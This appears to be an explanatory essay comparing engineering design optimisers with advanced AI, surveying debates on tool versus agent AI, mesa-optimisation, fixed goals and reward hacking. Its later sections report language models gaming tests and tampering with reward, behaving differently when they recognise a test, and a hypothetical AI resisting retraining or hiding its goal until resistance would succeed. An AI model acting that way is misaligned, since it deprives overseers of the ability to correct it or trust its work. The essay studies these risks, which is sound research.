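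### A circuit that picked up radio signals

Bird and Layzell describe this happening in physical hardware in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls steadily, that would run at 25,000 cycles a second. Oscillators normally use capacitors for timing, but he supplied only ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches to connect them. An evolutionary search set the switches, tested each circuit in the real hardware, and recombined the better ones.

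Circuits scored higher for a strong output signal, with a bonus for a steady frequency near the target. Transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so Layzell had to reward any strong signal, even noise, to give the search a starting point. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Layzell wanted circuits that oscillated stably, but some scored well without doing so. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over the two milliseconds of testing to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

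The radio explanation is an inference, but there is stronger evidence for a related case. In earlier experiments, circuits worked only while plugged into the oscilloscope measuring them, because they used it as a path to ground. When the researchers added an equivalent resistance to a simulation, the simulated circuit worked too. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

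Physical hardware made this possible because anything in the room could affect a test. The radio waves were there whether or not Layzell had thought of them, and transistors respond to many things besides their intended inputs. A simulated transistor responds only to what a programmer has included, and few people simulating an oscillator would include a nearby computer. Bird and three co-authors later wrote that the radio was possible only because the experiment relaxed many of the usual engineering constraints.

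The experiment is good evidence that a search may use means its designers did not intend, but weak evidence that it could use or affect anything outside a simulator. The heat and radio waves from the wing optimiser's computer do not enter the drag calculation, so no wing shape can benefit from them. The circuits also only received signals, and did nothing to the computers that sent them.

The first premise is therefore fairly safe to assume for wings, but much less so when the output can be any program, because the usual way to score a program is to run it. If the test computer is connected to a network, every candidate program can affect the outside world during the search, before anyone has seen an output.

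### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that powerful AI could stay as safe as ordinary software. He did so in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI and was represented by Yudkowsky, among others. He distinguished tools from agents. Both use the data they have to calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then shows a person the action and its likely consequences, while an agent carries the action out.

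Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. The user can ignore that route, and the program has no goal that would be served by tricking them into following it. He thought most software works this way, and that programmers could build a very intelligent tool by leaving out the instruction to act. The wing optimiser is clearly a tool in this sense.

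Karnofsky expected three objections. The first was that advanced AI would have to improve itself and so become an agent. He replied that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. The second was that collecting data is itself a risky action. He answered that a tool could work from fixed data and only recommend collecting more. The third was that people competing for power would build agents anyway. He accepted that this might happen, but thought such people would be unlikely to use anyone's theory of safe agents either.

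Showing people the plan is a safeguard if they can recognise a bad one. In *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to "prevent human suffering" comes up with two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases. Anyone who read the first plan would reject it.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that people often could not recognise a bad plan. A program might output a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but nobody can verify how the protein will fold. Making the program explain itself creates another problem, because someone has to define a good explanation. He adapted an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

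He also disputed that software usually asks permission before acting. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that ask for approval, but these are a small part of all software.

The point about explanations is strong for plans that work through people's beliefs, but weaker for physical designs. Nobody can work out from 720 heights why a wing has low drag, but engineers can test a model of it in a wind tunnel, and they could test the protein in a laboratory. Testing can replace understanding when the harm would show up early and on a small scale. It is a poor safeguard against a machine that copies itself, because the first test might release it.

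In the comments, Karnofsky applied his idea to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the objective until the policy looked safe before carrying it out. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's objective can refer only to its own sensory data, and that nobody would know what its internal models of the world meant. The wing optimiser avoids this problem because people defined its objective in terms of pressure, velocity and shape. Someone who wanted "a useful machine of any kind" would have no such definition.

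### Bostrom and Drexler

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom shifted attention from what a program does with its answer to how it searches for one. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes his warning that software produces dangerously creative plans once its abilities "reach a sufficiently high level". Gwern adds that a powerful tool would contain its own planners, which might take harmful steps while working on the answer.

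The second danger applies to searches with limited computing power, which need efficient ways to choose what to try. It does not apply to the imagined wing optimiser, which can simulate every wing and so does not need to plan its search. Yudkowsky gives the example of Rubik's Cube, where researchers could show that 20 moves are always enough to solve it only by inventing new methods and writing programs to apply them. A limited search for the best machine might likewise have to write programs along the way, even if nobody had asked for any.

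Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, replied that stronger optimisation can make a system safer. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers leave out anything that doesn't help it win. Similarly, optimising an AI system for one task tends to remove abilities that the task doesn't need. For this to make the system safer, Drexler wrote, the objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and the score must penalise resource use and side effects that matter to people. He proposed meeting society's needs with many such systems, which he called comprehensive AI services. His service for engineering design would turn a request into a specification, then generate, simulate and score candidate designs, much as the wing optimiser does.

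The thought experiment removes one of these safeguards. If computing costs nothing, nothing discourages unnecessary reasoning unless engineers add an artificial penalty for it. The penalty for side effects is also hard to set, since even Drela did not foresee most of the flaws in his objective. Drexler suggests training models to predict what people would disapprove of. Such models might flag a drooping car, but they would be less reliable for a kind of machine that nobody has seen.

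Drexler has a better answer to the worry that a tool would manipulate its users. Suppose design A would save 10 drag counts, but engineers would accept it only half the time. Design B would save 6, and a persuasive presentation would get it accepted 95% of the time. A program that maximises the expected saving recommends B, because 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. Drexler's program would calculate the saving as if engineers were certain to accept the advice, so it would recommend A, and a persuasive presentation would not raise its score. He warns that competition could still favour systems that give appealing but harmful advice, and he accepts that AI services could be used to build dangerous agents.

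### Why tools might not stay tools

Gwern's first argument is economic. If a person's checks take up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours checking a wing that took 60 hours to compute. Unlimited computing power would cut the total from 100 hours to 40, and the only way to save more time would be to cut the checking. In chess contests between teams of people and programs, the people at first improved the play. According to Gwern, by about 2007 their mistakes were increasingly causing losses.

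These examples probably overstate the pressure on aircraft makers. A chess move takes minutes and a bad one loses only a game, whereas a faulty wing can kill hundreds of people. Drexler similarly expects people to hand over split-second decisions but keep the strategic ones, where quality matters more than speed.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns faster if it can choose its own data, calculations and experiments. Bayesian optimisation, for example, chooses its own simulations. But a wing optimiser can choose its next simulation without being able to act on the outside world, so the argument shows that good tools will make choices internally, not that they need control of anything else.

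*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) uses a short story to show how a tool could lead to an agent without anyone intending it. A user asks a language model with no goals of its own for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that prompts the model for ideas, has it write code for each one, and runs the code. The model wrote this agent only because it was trained to give good answers, and an agent is a good answer to the user's question.

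In the story, the user doesn't run the program. Veedrac then imagines that the user had run it, and that copies of the program improved each other until they became an uncontrollable swarm. It is believable that someone would run such a program, and a commenter on Veedrac's post pointed to a tool that already let people operate a computer's command line through the language model GPT-3. The swarm is speculation, and Veedrac gives no way to estimate its likelihood and allows that the program might have crashed instead. Another commenter, Richard Ngo, objects that the post separates planning from acting too neatly, because an agent has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan.

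Veedrac agrees that strong optimisation is harmless in a narrow enough domain, such as solving equations with the Newton–Raphson method, but says that in a broad domain "a baseball sufficiently optimised for speed ends the world". The physics partly supports this. An ordinary baseball at 90% of the speed of light would have about as much energy as four million tonnes of TNT, enough to destroy a city, and its energy would grow without limit as it approached the speed of light. But somebody would have to build the launcher, and a cap on energy would rule it out. The example shows how badly an objective can go wrong when nothing else is constrained, but engineering problems rarely lack other constraints.

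In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues revived the idea of AI that does not act. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations. One part would generate theories and another would use them to answer questions, and both would estimate their uncertainty. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail against AI agents.

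Unlike Karnofsky's tool, which looks for the action with the best score, a Scientist AI would aim for accurate explanations, so it would be less likely to produce a dangerous plan unprompted. The older objections still apply to how people use it. Someone could repeatedly ask which action would most probably achieve a goal and have another program carry out each answer, which would turn the pair into an agent. Gwern's argument about learning also suggests a rival system that ran its own experiments would improve faster.

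### Strength, breadth and action

The two sides disagree about whether the danger comes from the strength of a program's search, the breadth of what it searches, or its ability to act. Comparing cases that combine these factors differently helps to separate them.

| Case | Strong search | Broad outputs | Acts without approval | Likely harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulate every wing and print the best | Yes | No | No | A bad wing, if nobody tests it |
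| Print random programs and never run them | No | Yes | No | Almost none |
| Trade shares automatically by simple rules | No | No | Yes | Financial losses |
| Simulate every machine and let people build the best | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly enormous |
| Search all programs and run the best at once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly enormous, with no time to check |

Hardly anyone in this debate would dispute the first three rows, but there is disagreement about the fourth. Karnofsky would rely on people to reject a harmful machine, and Drexler would avoid the case by giving each system a bounded task. Yudkowsky and Veedrac think the design itself may be dangerous, because people will build things they don't understand. Gwern expects competition to turn the fourth case into the fifth.

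The case in the fourth row is less safe than Karnofsky's argument implies, because approval protects people only from harms they can recognise or discover in a test. It is also very different from the wing optimiser. Extra computing power alone would not close that gap, since the program would still be choosing 720 heights. Engineers would have to let it design things whose failures they could not contain, and they could do that before anyone let it act on its own.

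## Whether advanced AI behaves like a design optimiser

The comparison between design optimisers and advanced AI rests on four premises:

1. Numeric optimisation produces advanced AI.
2. The finished AI is itself an optimiser.
3. It pursues one fixed objective.
4. It exploits gaps in that objective.

A finished wing satisfies only the first premise, because SNOPT shaped it but the wing itself doesn't optimise anything. The wing optimiser satisfies the other three but not the first, because people wrote its code by hand. So even if the first premise is true, advanced AI might be more like the wing than like the program that designed it.

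### Training a network and tuning a wing

A neural network calculates an output from an input, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training searches for weights that score well. Language models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the weights to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. Reinforcement learning then adjusts them to make answers like those that earned a high reward more likely.

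| | Tuning a wing | Training a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the program varies | 720 heights and an angle | Billions of weights |
| What it scores | The simulated drag of each shape | Predictions of text, then rewards for whole answers |
| Where the gradient comes from | The adjoint method | Backpropagation |
| What people keep | The final shape | The final weights |
| What the result does afterwards | Holds its shape | Calculates outputs for new inputs |

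Maier and colleagues write training in a form close to the wing problem:

minimise E(f_θ) + λΩ(f_θ) over θ

Here θ is the list of weights and f_θ is the network with those weights. E is the average error on the training data, Ω is a penalty that favours simpler or more robust networks, and λ sets the penalty's size.

They argue that the trained network never fully satisfies its objective, for three reasons, each with a rough counterpart in wing design. A network of limited size can't represent every function, just as 192 shape variables can't produce every wing that 720 can. The training data differ from the cases the network is later used on, as Drela's sampled lift coefficients differed from the rest of the flight range. And training stops before it reaches the best weights, as SNOPT sometimes stops slightly short of a minimum.

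Maier and colleagues treat each of these three errors as zero or more, but the last one can be negative. Suppose the weights that best fit the training data get 6% of new cases wrong, while a run that stopped early gets 5% wrong. Stopping early has then reduced the error, and engineers sometimes stop early for this reason. The conclusion still holds, because the sum of the three errors can't be negative and in practice is almost never zero.

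There is more disagreement about how much the score controls the result. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist points out that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people don't generally try to do so. The optimist replies that evolution gave very little guidance, whereas a language model has to match billions of examples of what to output. Both accept that training for one thing can produce another. Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Much like Drela, the breeders used a score that left out something they cared about.

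Reinforcement learning also differs from wing design in its starting point. SNOPT may move as far from the original wing as the constraints allow, but AI developers often penalise departures from the pretrained model. The program then maximises

expected reward − β × D(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the pretrained model, π is the new one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes very large if π often gives answers that π₀ almost never gives. At the exact optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). The table shows a made-up case in which a rare trick fools the scorer.

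| Answer | Old probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good answer | 50% | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| Poor answers | Just under 50% | 0 | 27% | 0.1% |
| Trick | 0.0001% | 5 | 0.008% | 95% |

The trick stays rare under the stronger penalty but becomes dominant under the weaker one. The penalty limits how far training can exploit the scorer's mistakes, without improving the scorer itself. Field inversion uses a similar penalty to keep a corrected turbulence model close to the original.

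The first premise is therefore true of today's leading AI systems. It explains how developers found the weights but does not establish what a network with those weights does.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the training process the base optimiser and a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimiser. They don't think every trained network is a mesa-optimiser. An image classifier, for example, is accurate because of its training and generally doesn't search when it labels a picture.

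Beren Millidge draws a related distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser searches afresh for each problem. An amortised optimiser learns from solved problems and then answers new ones from what it has learned. If c is a problem, x a possible answer and J the score, the two work like this:

Direct: for each new c, find the x that minimises J(x, c).

Amortised: find the weights φ that minimise the total error of f_φ(cᵢ) on solved problems cᵢ, then answer each new c with f_φ(c).

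Finding square roots shows the difference between direct and amortised optimisers. A direct optimiser finds the root of c by adjusting x until (x² − c)² is as small as possible. An amortised one might learn from two solved cases, √1 = 1 and √4 = 2, and fit the straight line x = (c + 2)/3. For c = 2.25, the line gives 1.42, close to the true 1.5, and takes almost no time. For c = 100, it gives 34 instead of 10. A direct search can find the correct root, though it may need more steps.

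The wing optimiser is direct because it searches for a new shape each time it is given a problem. DeepMind's learned simulator amortised the flow calculation, but the search for a good airfoil was still direct. A fully amortised wing designer would take the required lift and speed and output all 720 heights at once, without simulating anything.

According to Millidge, most modern machine learning is amortised, which affects how it can fail. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can produce answers completely unlike its earlier ones, while an amortised optimiser tends to stay near its training data. In Millidge's example, a language model is asked for a textbook from the year 2100, and more computing power would only make it better at predicting what people today would write under that title.

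Many systems combine direct and amortised optimisation. AlphaGo used networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and a tree search to choose among the moves. People seem to combine the two as well, working from habit on familiar tasks and planning on difficult new ones. Millidge expected advanced AI to use a mixture of both, mainly amortised, but was very unsure.

Language models have since become more like direct optimisers in at least one way. Millidge described step-by-step reasoning in text as a very basic form of direct optimisation, and developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that models did better on difficult science questions when they had a larger budget for reasoning. Searches also typically benefit from extra time on a single problem, although a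 model's reasoning need not compare many candidates or use an explicit score.

Engineers can also put a model inside a search. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has language models propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. The whole system is clearly a direct optimiser, even if the model inside it only makes educated guesses. The same was true when the language-model agent ran CMA-ES to design wings.

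It is less clear whether networks search internally. Millidge mentions language models that can solve linear regression problems given in their input, perhaps by running something like gradient descent inside the network. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, mentions in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company's researchers have mapped circuits that handle rhyming. In that research, Claude seemed to pick a rhyming word before writing the line that leads up to it. This is evidence of looking a few words ahead, but not of a search nearly as thorough as SNOPT's.

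Millidge thought a powerful search would be hard to fit inside a network that performs a fixed number of steps for each word. But nobody knows exactly what such a search requires, and a model can carry intermediate results forward in the text it writes. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* says a direct optimiser sounds almost the same as a mesa-optimiser. The main difference is where the search comes from. Programmers wrote AlphaGo's tree search, whereas a mesa-optimiser's search would arise in training, perhaps without anyone noticing.

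The second premise is therefore partly true. It is truer of a model that reasons at length or works inside a search loop than of one that answers immediately.

### Whether the objective is single and fixed

The wing optimiser has one objective, which nothing it finds can change. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), by the blogger nostalgebraist, asks why so many people expect advanced AI to be like this. They picture a fixed final goal as a "wrapper" around all the system's abilities that determines which ones it uses. But the wrapper doesn't explain the abilities, because a goal of making paperclips doesn't enable a system to win at chess. People can plan across many areas of life even though their goals change, often with their consent. Nostalgebraist accepts that a system that already had a fixed goal would try to protect it, but this doesn't explain how the system would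 come to have one.

Development may also select against rigid goals. If an engineering AI cared only about low drag and its owners decided to retrain it to reduce noise, it would have a reason to resist. If they caught it resisting, they would probably delete it. A more flexible system would accept the change and stay in use. This argument is reasonable for systems that people can observe and correct, but weaker for a system that can hide its goal until resistance would succeed.

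Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, objects to the idea that reinforcement learning makes a system pursue reward. In a simple version of the method, after the network takes action a in situation s and gets reward r, the program changes the weights by

Δθ = αr∇log π(a | s)

where α is the step size and π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that action. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time. But r appears only in this update, and the network can go on acting after training even if nobody calculates a reward. The wing optimiser, by contrast, needs the drag in every round to decide where to go next.

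Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to the rubbish going in the bin. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, it may not want to press it. Selecting systems for high reward doesn't show that they want reward, because it also selects for everything that reliably accompanied the reward, such as tidying up.

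This argument is persuasive against the idea that reward *must* become the goal, but Turner restricts it to training without planning. He suspects that the key factor is how much of a system's computation goes into search while it runs. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. A network might also learn to plan internally, even when the training method does no planning. In a later essay, Turner grants that language models have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

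Hubinger and colleagues agree that a trained system may not pursue its training score, and see this as a danger. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that searches for red things would get a perfect score. If it then meets blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may head competently for the red objects, following a steady objective that nobody chose.

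Their case depends on the stated assumption that internal search will come with a coherent objective. They call this reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. If it isn't sufficient, a network could plan well for its current task without having any lasting goal.

### The dispute over Amodei's essay

This disagreement came up again in January 2026, when Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that predictions of inevitable disaster wrongly assume that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In his account, models learn many humanlike personas from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these instead of creating a new goal.

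Amodei expects AI models to develop many strange behaviours, some persistent and some destructive, and thinks a capable model with both kinds could endanger humanity. He has unusually good access to evidence about how these models behave, but he also has a commercial interest in people believing that developers can manage them.

A comment on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to the essay, objected that the single goal is not a hidden assumption but "a carefully argued conclusion". Even a system with several goals may end up serving only one, if the value it gets from the others levels off sooner. For example, suppose it divides resources R between x and y to maximise

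(1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − 1/(1 + y))

Each part can contribute at most 1, but the second approaches its limit more slowly.

| Total resources R | Best x | Best y | Share going to y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 61% |
| 100 | 9.0 | 91.0 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 9,981.6 | 99.8% |

The calculation shows that complicated goals don't guarantee balanced behaviour. But it starts from the assumption, which Amodei doubts, that the system maximises a fixed formula over everything it can get.

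Steven Byrnes gave a fuller argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026). Byrnes thinks a machine that can found companies or invent new sciences has only two practical ways to find actions that work: searching for actions that bring about a desired future, and imitating people. He says today's language models rely mostly on imitation and so aren't ruthless by default. But he thinks imitation can't take AI far beyond what people already know, so someone will eventually build a superintelligence that relies on search, and it will use any means available unless its designers find a way to prevent it.

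To support this, Byrnes imagines a sealed box where millions of language models work for the equivalent of thousands of years. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their mistakes would pile up. He thinks the only way that would work is to judge ideas by their consequences, and that this would gradually outweigh what the models had learned from people.

The argument's weakest step is the inference that an AI that judges ideas by their consequences will be ruthless. People judge ideas that way too, and most keep their social instincts. A commenter suggested that a model might learn how humans invent things, along with their restraint, and noted that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of training. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which came seven months after Byrnes's essay, shows that an AI model can settle a question people had not, but not how much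 of that ability came from imitation and how much from search.

### Steady errors and scattered ones

Hägele and colleagues tried to measure whether models fail like a system pursuing the wrong goal. They had each model do the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 13, the squared error is 9 and all of it comes from bias. If it outputs 7 half the time and 13 half the time, the squared error is still 9, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

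The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the largest of which had 32 billion weights. They answered exam questions in science and general knowledge, made real software repairs, and answered questions about AI safety, usually attempting each task at least 30 times. For the software repairs, the score depended on which automated tests the model's code passed.

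For every model, error-incoherence was higher on tasks that involved longer reasoning or more actions. These tasks were also harder, so the team compared attempts at the same task. The longer half of the attempts was more incoherent than the shorter half, even though the two were about equally successful. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy.

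In another experiment, they trained networks to copy an optimiser. The optimiser moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and A sets the curvature, which was 50 times greater in the steepest direction than in the shallowest. Each network learned to output the optimiser's next step from its current position, and then had to find its own way down. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

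The wing optimiser's errors would be almost entirely bias. It reached nearly the same wing even from random starting shapes, and Drela's program would presumably add the same bumps every time he ran it. The language models were clearly different in this respect.

The results are weaker evidence about goals. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes more consistent. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, total error drops from 10 to 2, but incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. A model can also make a consistent mistake on an exam question without having a wrong goal, and a model with one firm goal could still get varied results by trying different methods. The tests also used models from 2025, which are well behind the current ones.

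Hägele and colleagues caution that they chose tasks where the score matched what people wanted. They worry that if the training objective is wrong, bias will dominate as models get better at meeting it, which is how a design optimiser fails.

### Cheating on the score

Turner points out that AI researchers use "reward hacking" to mean two different things. One is seeking the reward signal itself, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. The other, specification gaming, is finding an unintended way to do well on the task as written, such as entering the expected answers to software tests instead of writing a program that computes them.

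Language models often cut corners. Turner found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, did so fairly often. Models tamper with their own reward much less often. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards such tampering, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner acknowledges that a model's motives are hard to tell apart, because a model that writes about getting a high reward may only mean doing well.

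The design optimisers that went wrong all gamed a specification in this sense. Drela's program never altered its drag formula, and the aircraft brake designs that scored well by causing a numerical overflow didn't change the scoring code. The fourth premise therefore has better support than the third. It also doesn't depend on the third, because a model can exploit a badly written test without having any lasting goal.

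Language models can come to cheat in a very different way, however. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in real training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave badly in other ways as well. Amodei attributes this to Claude coming to see itself as a "bad person". That explanation is hard to verify, but the problem went away when Anthropic changed the instructions to invite cheating, on the grounds that this would help people understand the environments. A wing optimiser that exploits a weak thickness limit doesn't then start breaking its lift constraint, and adding a comment to its code wouldn't change its behaviour.

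Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely, partly because models may learn from human writing that clever AIs always try to get reward. A model that takes itself to be a clever AI might then copy that behaviour. A wing optimiser such as SNOPT can't do this either, because it has no human writing to learn from and responds only to the numbers it receives.

These influences affect how people can prevent the problem. A wing designer can only repair the score, the simulator or the constraints, whereas AI developers can also change the examples or instructions that a model sees. But sensitivity to context makes models harder to test than SNOPT, which produces the same wing whether or not it is being tested. In tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered the internal state of a test model so that it no longer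 treated the situation as a test, it behaved worse.

### Planning with a learned model of the world

Some proposed designs would make advanced AI much more like a design optimiser. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, described one in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), and has since called the approach objective-driven AI. One part of the system estimates the current state of the world. A learned world model predicts how the state would change after each possible action, and a cost module scores the predicted states. The system then looks for a series of actions a₁, a₂, … that will

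minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … subject to sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state at time t, C is the cost and P is the world model. It carries out the first action or two, observes what happens and plans again.

This is almost the same as the wing problem. The actions replace the surface heights, the world model replaces the flow equations, and the cost replaces the drag. If the world model is a neural network, the search can use gradients, as DeepMind's program did when it shaped a landscape to steer water. The second premise would then be true by design. The third would be largely true, because learning can't change one part of LeCun's cost module, though another part learns to predict future costs.

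LeCun regards the explicit objective as a safety feature because engineers could write limits into it that the system would have to respect when choosing its actions. Wing designers already set limits such as minimum thicknesses. But limits help only if people know which ones to write and the world model is accurate for the actions that the search finds. Several optimisers using a learned model of cars have already produced the same unrealistic drooping rear end. An objective-driven system would make such mistakes while acting in the world, where nobody can discard a bad attempt.

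Byrnes considers the safety of LeCun's design an unsolved problem. In his example, an AI given the harmless-sounding goal of making a person happy searches for whatever most reliably produces happiness, which might be drugging them by force. He doesn't object to ruthless planners that play chess or design chips, where the range of possible actions is narrow.

It is uncertain whether this design can match today's best language models. Planning has been extremely effective in board games, where the rules are known and there are few possible moves. Millidge notes that it struggles when there are very many possible actions, when chance plays a large part, or when the system can see only part of the situation. All three conditions are normal outside a simulator, which is one reason Millidge expected AI systems to rely mostly on learned habits.
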